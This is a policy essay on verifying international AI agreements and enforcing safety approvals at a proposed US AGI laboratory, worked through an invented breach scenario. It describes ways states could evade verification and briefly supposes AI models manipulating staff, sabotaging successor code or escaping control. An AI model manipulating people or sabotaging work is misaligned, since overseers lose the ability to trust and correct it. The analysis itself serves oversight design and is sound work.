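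Locating declared chips is the inspectors' easiest task. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes them. Later, they could also check a chip's rough location remotely by having it answer signals from several servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

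Inspectors could rule out a forbidden training run at a data centre by accounting for how its chips were used. In an invented example, a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a forbidden run would need 5 million. The operator would have to prove that it used more than 16.6 million chip-hours for permitted work, leaving too few for the forbidden run. Inspectors would need to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country, because a government might be able to link several centres for a single run. Ten such centres with 4 million unexplained chip-hours each would have 40 million in total.

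An honest operator's report can also leave some computation unexplained. Training runs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that would otherwise take 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the operator reported the lower figure, a third of the operations would seem unaccounted for, and a cheating operator could offer the same excuse.

Inspectors could test the operator's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The operator would hand over its code, data and snapshots of the model at various stages. For each segment they checked, inspectors would train the model from one snapshot to the next and see whether the result matched the later snapshot. If the operator had faked 1% of the segments and the comparison was reliable, checking 300 segments at random would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

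This would expose almost everything the laboratory wanted to hide, so the work would have to take place in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, and no such centre exists. A less intrusive option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but a small group can answer users' questions by itself. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely while allowing only a little data in and out of the group. Better methods of training on scattered chips could defeat this limit.

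Part of confirming that a test is genuine is checking that the model tested is the model in use. Inspectors can do this without seeing either model's weights by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. If the two hashes match, the models are the same. The chips that calculate the hashes must be secure enough to stop the laboratory from faking them. The inspectors' test questions may also need protection, because a laboratory that knew them could train its model to pass.

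| What inspectors would check | What they might learn | Time to develop the tool, as Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are where they should be, using visits and cameras | Number and location of chips | None; inspectors could start immediately |
| Groups of chips cannot join a large training run, using limits on data traffic | Layout of the data centre | Less than a year |
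| The tested model is the one in use, using hashes on secure chips | Little, if the chips are secure | 1–4 years |
| A declared training run happened as described, using partial repeats | Code, training data and snapshots of the model | 1–5 years |
| Chips do only permitted work, using a secure processor attached to each one | Depends on what the processor reports | 2–5 years |

The estimates in the table assume that someone does the work. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors with enough access could often stand in for tools that are not ready. For instance, inspectors could read a laboratory's code or watch its tests instead of waiting for secure chips. But a secret laboratory would resist this kind of access most.

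### Combining imperfect checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, because each could fail. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own intelligence agencies.

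Power readings are a good example of why the layers have to be used together. A meter can help inspectors estimate how much work a data centre did, but not whether the work was permitted. A government might also disguise training by running chips less efficiently, which Scher and Thiergart suggest might add about 20% to the cost. Inspectors would learn much more from data intercepted between the chips, but both sides would have to trust the device that intercepted it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from the records what the computations were.

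Governments could use whistleblowers and interviews with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to evade monitoring equipment until researchers make substantial progress. How well whistleblowing and interviews would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A state laboratory would have an advantage in hiding violations because it could admit only people it trusted and threaten to prosecute anyone who talked. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers and guaranteeing asylum for them and their families. The agreement would also have to require each country to let staff legally give inspectors classified evidence.

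Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on AI research. One is to station full-time auditors inside important laboratories, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done with its resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Another is an international search warrant, which might need approval from a judge appointed with the host country's consent. Requiring the judge's approval would protect the host against searches without specific grounds, but the host government could refuse to agree on a judge.

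Even perfect verification would prove only that a country had followed the agreed rules. Baker and colleagues stress that someone must separately work out whether those rules make AI safe. For example, inspectors could confirm that a model had scored below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but not that the test measured those abilities well.

Scher and Thiergart briefly consider a more ambitious agreement, under which an international body would approve or reject safety cases. Inspectors would then check that the laboratory had trained and tested the model as promised and was using it only for the approved purpose. If the safety case relied on filters to block dangerous outputs, the laboratory would have to keep the weights in a few secure places so that inspectors could check that the filters stayed on. This would be an international version of licensing. The body would need to protect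 its decisions from members who wanted to hold back a rival.

### The second laboratory

A government could give inspectors complete access to its official AGI laboratory and do the forbidden work somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden sites is the task most likely to fail first as dangerous models need less computation. They are more confident about known sites, where inspectors could monitor every chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. But they considered only technical feasibility. In practice, the host government's guards would control the building, so inspectors would need the government's cooperation to cut the power.

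Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI has identified large facilities that hold only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, though it was not trying to find every site. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Smaller known companies own some of the rest, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and hidden laboratories could be using some of them.

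New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a declared data centre. They would then have to search only for chips that a country had hidden before the agreement began, so starting the records early would help.

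Research is harder to detect than large-scale training. Scher cites an earlier finding that about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every set of eight chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger, more visible data centre to test which of its ideas worked at scale.

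### Why a state would let inspectors in

A government is most likely to accept inspectors if its rival accepts them too. Baker and colleagues explain that a country slowing down alone may fall behind without becoming much safer, because an uncontrolled model built by its rival could harm it anyway. Inspectors would let each government see that the other was also slowing down. They would also give the managers of a state laboratory a reason unrelated to domestic politics to obey the rules, since a violation might free the rival to start racing again.

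Reciprocal inspections have worked at weapons factories before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side checked what left the other's plant, so neither had to open its production lines to the other. An AI agreement could begin with similarly limited checks, such as counting chips and restricting data traffic, and add tests of models once the tools for protecting secrets had improved.

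Equal rules could burden the two countries unequally. If most of the world's AI chips were in the United States, most of the inspections would be too. Scher and Thiergart imagine an agreement in which China mainly inspects American laboratories and perhaps receives access to older American models or a share of the economic gains. An American president seems unlikely to accept this unless the alternative was something like war, which is how their scenario begins.

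The United States and China have only started talking about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise would be hard to verify because inspectors would have to examine the software inside each country's military command systems.

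A government could make inspections easier long before it agreed to them. The NRC advises designers of nuclear plants to plan for IAEA safeguards from the start, because adding them later is slow and expensive. The builders of a state AGI laboratory could do the same by leaving room for cameras and meters, buying chips with suitable security features and keeping tamper-proof records of every training run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a US project have its own team to develop verification tools. Domestic inspectors could use the same equipment and records whether or not foreign inspectors ever arrived.

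## A proposed US AGI project tested against each enforcer

The verification team is one of seven safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a US government AGI project. The design is probably the most detailed published. It draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start such a project. The central feature is a board of civilian experts with the legal power to forbid the laboratory from training or using a model.

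### A board that has to approve each step

Congress would create the board by statute. The board would mainly decide whether the project may train a large model with more computation than before, and whether it may use a finished model for particular kinds of research. Board members could visit data centres, read documents and question staff as freely as the contractors who work there can.

The researchers would have to present a safety case to the board at four checkpoints:

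1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data
2. after pre-training, before they refine the model for particular tasks and add safety features
3. before internal deployment, meaning the laboratory's own use of the model
4. before each expansion of the model's permissions, such as access to new systems or more computing power

A model would need a supermajority of the board to pass a checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse does not give the fraction, but a two-thirds requirement on a five-member board would mean four votes, so any two members could block a model. Decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new kind of test, would need only a simple majority. The board could also approve a model for only some purposes.

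The board would decide how much risk is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure reliably for an AI model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers cannot yet write complete safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point.

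Any member of the technical staff could start a pause by contacting one designated colleague, who would halt the training run, much as anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The designated colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would hear about it a few hours later. If lower levels could not settle the matter, the board would decide whether to resume training. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same designated person, because data centres cut off from outside networks could not have a remote switch.

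A special inspector general would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether its safety methods worked. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate, at each checkpoint, the probability of disasters such as losing control of the model. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps this team apart from the people who manage the risks, because people who have to decide whether a risk is worth taking may bias the estimate. The verification project could be based at an Energy Department laboratory such as Sandia, with looser secrecy than the AGI project itself, since tools for checking a treaty are less sensitive than a powerful model.

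### Stronger powers, same weak point

Hastings-Woodhouse looked for precedents in the Manhattan Project, which set up an Interim Committee in 1945 to advise the president on nuclear energy. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. The AGI board's experts would be full members with votes.

The president and Senate would choose the AGI board's members in the same way as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Energy Secretary may reject that board's recommendations, but the AGI project would have to obey its board, much as nuclear plant operators must obey the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

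Hastings-Woodhouse does not say what happens if the president dismisses board members, leaves their seats empty or tells the laboratory to ignore them. The design came out in September 2025, nine months before the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets that ruling as covering the NRC's commissioners, so members of an AGI board with similar powers would probably have no protection from dismissal either.

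It is also unclear how independent the board would be of the laboratory's management. Hastings-Woodhouse counts it as part of the project's leadership and has it approve the plan for using AI in the project's own research. Members who had approved that plan might be reluctant to reject a safety case that followed from it. Congress could reduce the problem by giving the board its own budget and staff and limiting its role to judging the laboratory's proposals.

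### An invented breach

In this invented scenario, the Defense Department owns an AGI laboratory, a contractor runs it, and the work is a compartmented programme. A statute forbids the laboratory from using a new model for research until an outside body has approved its safety case.

On day 0, the laboratory finishes training a model that is much better at AI research than the last one. The review of its safety case will take six weeks. That same week, intelligence officers report that a rival country has started using a similar model. With the president's spoken approval, the laboratory's director immediately lets 40 researchers use the new model to write code and design experiments for its successor. The laboratory will begin training the successor on day 42.

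Six weeks could be a long time if AI speeds up research. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of AI making research 30 times faster, in which case people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. At that speed, six weeks of research would equal about three and a half years at the old pace. Even a fivefold increase would fit 30 weeks of work into six. After day 42, stopping the model would also achieve less, because the code it wrote, including any sabotage, would already be part of its successor.

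No model has escaped and no alarm has sounded, so an enforcer would first have to find out that people are using the model without approval. It would then have to prove the unapproved use, but not that the model is dangerous.

### Tracing the breach

Suppose the enforcer is a regulator that registers the laboratory, as the CDC registers germ laboratories, and inspects it every 90 days. If the breach began at a random time between visits, the chance of an inspection within 42 days would be 42/90, or about 47%. If the inspectors then needed two weeks to confirm the breach and issue a stop order, they would have to arrive within 28 days, and the chance would fall to 31%. If the director began the breach the day after an inspection, the chance would be zero. An inspector stationed at the laboratory could discover the breach within days, but only if the department had given that inspector access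 to the compartment.

Once the regulator knew of the breach, it could suspend the laboratory's registration, as the CDC did at Fort Detrick. A regulator that could only advise, like the nuclear weapons safety board, would be nearly useless. The board's normal process can take 17 months, and its emergency process would send the question to the president, who has already approved the breach.

An inspector general might learn of the breach sooner. In the scenario, an engineer calls the hotline on day 5. Investigators read the model's usage logs without asking the managers and confirm the breach on day 8. The inspector general reports it to the Defense Secretary as flagrant, and the Secretary has seven days to send the report to Congress, so it arrives by day 15. Meanwhile, the researchers keep using the model, because an inspector general cannot order them to stop.

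But the Defense Secretary could block the investigation on national security grounds, or the programme's managers could decline to clear the inspector general to know about it, as the White House did for ten months with the NSA's secret surveillance. The engineer might also never call. A 2013 law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but experts disagree so much about AI risks that such a danger could be hard to prove. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress could also protect anyone who reports a missing approval, which is much easier to prove.

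A cleared committee would receive the inspector general's report on day 15. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, proposes a small joint congressional committee on AGI with subpoena power and its own specialist staff. Marsh thinks the existing science and commerce committees are too big and too busy for the job. The new committee could summon the director within a week and might have the expertise to understand the answers. But forcing the laboratory to stop would take a new law, which the president could veto. Members could threaten to cut next year's budget, but the successor would be in training long before then.

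A court could issue a temporary order within days if someone brought a case. But no outsider knows about the breach, and the government would invoke the state secrets privilege against anyone who found out and sued. The judge would also have to weigh an uncertain danger against the president's claim that the country was losing a race. The ruling in the Oak Ridge mercury case took about seven months, five times as long as the laboratory needs, even though the department had admitted the pollution.

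International inspectors would probably not be in the building, because the United States has kept them out of sites that matter directly to national security. Even if they were, they couldn't tell what the model was doing by looking at the chips. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, forbidden computation leaves no physical trace, unlike enriching uranium for a bomb. An agreement could require secure chips to compare the model in use with the last approved one, which might reveal the breach within a day. But the inspectors would report the breach to governments, including the rival's, which would learn that the Americans had a new model and were skipping their own safety checks to use it. The rival might respond by skipping its own checks.

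Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have an advantage because it would already be reviewing the model's safety case. If its staff watched the usage logs, they would see the breach within a day or two. The statute would forbid the use until four members agreed to it, so the board would not have to persuade anyone to make it unlawful.

But someone would still have to switch the model off. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would let junior staff pause a training run, but this model has finished training, so Congress would need to extend the power to models in use. Even then, the person designated to carry out a pause would work for the project, under a director who wants to continue.

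The president could then change the board. Suppose three of the five members vote to approve the model, short of the required two-thirds, and the president dismisses the two who refused. The remaining three could approve the model immediately if the law requires two-thirds of the members still serving. If the law instead requires two-thirds of all five seats, they would need a fourth vote, and the Senate would have to confirm another member. Confirmation took more than a year for each of the nuclear safety board's last two members. The law would also have to forbid temporary appointments, or the president could fill the seat without the Senate.

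The table gives each enforcer's position in the scenario. The times are estimates.

| Enforcer | Can it get in and understand what it sees? | Who appoints, funds and dismisses it? | What can it order? | How fast could it act? | Who can undo its decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with inspectors | Yes, if its inspectors are in the compartment | President appoints and can probably dismiss; Congress funds | A halt | Days with a resident inspector; probably too late with quarterly visits | President, by changing its members; Congress |
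| Inspector general | Yes, unless the Defense Secretary blocks the inquiry; may lack AI expertise | President appoints and dismisses; Congress funds | Nothing; it reports and recommends | Report reaches Congress by day 15 | Department can ignore its advice |
| Cleared committee | Partly, through briefings and subpoenas; needs expert staff | Voters and party leaders choose members; Congress funds | Nothing alone; Congress can pass a law | Hearing by about day 22; law takes months | President can veto the law |
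| Court | A judge can read secret files, but only after someone sues | President appoints, for life; Congress funds | An injunction | Probably months | Higher courts; Congress |
| International inspectors | Only if an agreement opens the laboratory | Member states | Nothing; they report to governments | About a day with automatic checks on the model; otherwise perhaps never | The United States can refuse entry or leave the agreement |
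| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Yes | President appoints and can probably dismiss; Congress funds | A halt, and nobody may use the model without its approval | One or two days | President, by changing its members; Congress |

### Combining an investigator with a licensing body

Only the regulator and the board could order a stop before day 42, and both need reliable information from inside the laboratory, which an inspector general is well placed to supply. In the scenario, the inspector general could send the evidence to the licensing board on day 8 without going through the Defense Secretary, and the board could order a halt on day 9. This arrangement would not require giving the inspector general the power to stop anything or the board its own network of informants.

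This pairing would work best if the two bodies watched different things. The board's staff would read the usage logs the laboratory gave them, while the inspector general's staff would look for what the laboratory had left out, such as a second copy of the model on computers it had not listed. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the inspector general's team to one at Anthropic that looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail.

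The obvious weakness of the pairing is that the president could dismiss both the inspector general and the board members on the same day. Congress could require their staffs to keep sharing evidence with each other and with a cleared committee after a dismissal. But the staffs would still depend on the laboratory for access and on someone there being willing to obey the halt.

Hardware might eventually reduce that dependence. Hastings-Woodhouse describes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The RAND Corporation studied the idea mainly as a way to strengthen export controls, but a domestic board could also issue licences that let the laboratory's chips run only approved models. If the board did not renew a licence, the chips would stop without anyone having to give an order. RAND thought such technology possible but perhaps several years away, and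 chips that check which model they are running would be harder to build than chips that only check for a valid licence. The president could still order engineers to replace the chips or defeat the lock, though that would take more time and involve more people than a spoken approval.

### Releasing money at each checkpoint

Congress could release the project's money in stages and make each payment depend on the board's approval. Federal officials commit a crime if they knowingly and wilfully spend money that Congress has not provided, so the laboratory's managers would have a personal reason to wait for the board's approval. The threat of prosecution is weaker if the president controls the prosecutors and can pardon the managers.

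Staged funding works better as a check on pre-training than on internal deployment. Pre-training requires a great deal of money for computing, so withholding it would prevent the run. By the time of internal deployment in the scenario, the laboratory has already paid for the computers, the electricity and the researchers' salaries. Letting 40 people use the finished model costs almost nothing extra, so withholding money at that stage would not stop them.

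Congress could instead withhold money for the next training run until the board certifies that nobody used an unapproved model to write the successor's code. If the laboratory used the current model before approval to save six weeks, it would have no money to train the successor on day 42, and the director would lose the early start that motivated the violation.

The law would have to cover classified budgets and stop the Defense Department from moving in money from other programmes. It should also preserve funding for security and safety research, because a laboratory that cannot pay its guards or safety staff is more dangerous than one that is behind schedule.

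### When the laboratory refuses access

The scenario could easily go wrong earlier if the laboratory refused to show the usage logs to the board or the inspector general. Congress could require an automatic report to a cleared committee after each refusal.

The nuclear safety board's six-monthly reports to Congress are a weak version of this rule. The Energy Department refused one of the board's requests on 28 January 2026. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported the refusal to Congress on 10 July, 163 days later. In the scenario, a report with the same delay would arrive nearly four months after the successor began training.

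The department could also avoid formally refusing requests. In April, Lee (2026) asked the Energy Secretary either to say by the end of May how the department would meet the board's requests or to deny them formally. The Secretary had done neither by July, and reporting this to Congress did not restore the board's full access to the Nevada site.

An AGI law could treat any request as refused if the laboratory did not meet it within 24 hours. A computer system could then notify the committee, the board and the inspector general simultaneously, so no official would have to decide whether to forward bad news. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for dangerous capabilities, modelled on CRITIC, a government system that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time for such a message to reach the White House from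 nine and a half hours to less than one.

Faster reports would still only inform people. The rule would be much stronger if an unmet request also suspended the laboratory's approval to run the model in question. The managers would then have to show the logs or stop running the model, and the department's lawyers would lose their reason to delay. The board could abuse this by asking for many irrelevant documents, so only requests for a short list of records in the statute should trigger the suspension, such as usage logs, test results and the location of every copy of the weights.

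### An empty board

If no vote meant no approval, dismissing every member would not make the early use of the model lawful, and the president in the scenario would need four members in office before the successor could start training. But the Senate could then shut the project down by refusing to confirm anyone. Some senators would welcome that, and a president would fairly object that Congress had funded a laboratory and then let a Senate majority, which is a minority of Congress as a whole, close it. That majority might be using appointments to do what it could not do by passing a law.

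Existing approvals could remain valid for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while the seats were empty. The laboratory could keep using older models but could not train a larger model or give a new model access to its systems. Staff would need to be able to pause work, fix security flaws and tighten a model's restrictions without a vote, since waiting for a quorum would make the laboratory less safe.

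Of the four measures, the rule on empty boards would most constrain a president who was willing to dismiss board members but not to break the law openly. It would not uncover a secret breach, so it needs the inspector general and the automatic reports. Tying money to conduct would give a director who expected to get away with breaking the rules a financial reason to follow them. None of the four would stop a president with a majority in both houses, because Congress could repeal the rules or hide an exemption in a spending bill.

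### Leaks, scarce experts and capture

Every enforcer adds people who know secrets, and a government might reasonably want to keep that number low. A board with 20 or 30 staff would add few people to a project with thousands of employees and contractors. The board's staff would need to read logs and run tests inside the laboratory, but they would not need to take a copy of the model away. Project staff who can take a complaint to an inspector general or a board also have less reason to take it to a newspaper.

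Centralising the work may increase the danger of theft. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes that a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more resources for protecting them, but might also provoke larger and earlier attacks. If so, someone independent should test the laboratory's security, because its managers would have an incentive to call it adequate.

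Secrecy can also protect managers from criticism. Marsh warns that a race with China could make it easier for leaders to claim that only they should have access to the most powerful models and that transparency would slow the country down. The director in the scenario could use the same argument to keep the inspector general out. The claim would deserve more weight if the government made it in writing, about a particular document, to someone cleared to read it.

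Finding qualified people would be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of some basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk, and warns against assuming that a good publication record in machine learning qualifies someone to judge a safety case. The project might also have hired many of the people who are qualified to judge one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and people who test military technology.

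Marsh notes that the federal government pays less than AI companies and even AI nonprofits. Marsh suggests borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, which would keep paying most of their salaries, and putting the best people in small teams with broad duties. This would help a board that oversees one laboratory and needs only dozens of experts. But borrowed staff may feel loyal to the organisation that pays them, so the board should not borrow from the laboratory's contractor or suppliers. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the board match the laboratory's salaries.

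The board could be captured even if its members were well paid. It would have only one laboratory to oversee, and its members would read alarming intelligence about the rival every week, so they might come to see each approval as a patriotic duty. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became a promoter of nuclear power in much the same way. A supermajority requirement would help, because two independent members out of five could block a bad decision. It would also help to send the risk monitoring team's estimates to a cleared committee as well as the board, because the board would then have to explain why it approved a model after its own experts had estimated a high risk of disaster.

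### A board with too much power

A board that could veto any important model in the country's only AGI project would be very powerful. Two unelected experts could delay a medical breakthrough or a weapon the president considered vital. They might also use their votes to bargain over matters unrelated to safety.

Hastings-Woodhouse responds by limiting the board to technical questions. It could decide whether a model is safe to train or use, but not what the country should do with it or how to negotiate with a rival after a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse admits the line between technical and political questions is blurred. For example, the board could check whether a model used for intelligence forecasts tends to invent things, but whether other countries would feel threatened by those forecasts is a political question. Fear of falling behind could also affect how much technical risk board members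 accept.

The limit is still useful, because the board would have no power to use the models. It could not order an AI system to spy on anyone, and a member who wanted to seize power could do little with a veto. The director and the president could do far more with the models, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should prepare for an attempted coup by its own insiders. Members should have to explain each refusal in writing so that the laboratory knows what to fix, and the laboratory should be able to submit a revised safety case quickly so that a refusal need not be permanent.

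### The cost of waiting

The hardest objection is that the US could lose the race to AGI by waiting. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that following the design would effectively delay AGI until researchers can write convincing safety cases for much more capable models. A rival with no such rule would continue development, and its AGI might be both hostile and unsafe.

In the scenario, the choice depends on two probabilities and two harms. Call the chance that using the model early causes a catastrophe that the review would have prevented r, and the harm from that catastrophe H. Call the chance that waiting six weeks lets the rival win a race it would otherwise have lost q, and the harm from losing L. The laboratory should wait if

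rH > qL

If r were 1% and q were 3%, for example, waiting would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than three times as bad as losing the race. Permanent loss of control over a powerful AI system could easily be that bad, since the country would lose whatever it hoped to gain from winning. But a president who thought a rival's victory would end national independence might disagree, and neither the board nor anyone else could settle the matter with a safety test.

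The director in the scenario would be the worst person to estimate r and q, because a low r and a high q both justify going ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the risk monitoring team estimate the danger from the model, and a separate intelligence body, with no part in building it, assess the rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks Western observers have often overestimated China's progress in AI.

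A single government project would at least not have to race other American laboratories. Forethought points out that competing projects have an incentive to move fast and may therefore neglect safety. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could set a single threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. Both advantages disappear if the government cites the foreign rival to waive the threshold whenever it is inconvenient.

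The board could shorten the wait without giving up its veto. On day 0, it might let researchers use the new model to find security flaws in an isolated copy of the laboratory's network, but not to write the successor's code. It could also begin reviewing the safety case during training, so only the final tests remained when the model was finished. If this reduced the review from six weeks to two, the director would have much less to gain by breaking the rule.

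In a real emergency, the law could let the president approve a model that the board had refused or not yet considered. Without this power, a president who believed the country was in danger would probably act anyway and hide it. A narrow written exemption lasting perhaps 30 days would be enough. It should include the estimates of r and q from the two separate teams, and go to a cleared committee and the inspector general before anyone switches the model on. The president in the scenario could still have let the 40 researchers start on day 0, but only by signing such an exemption.
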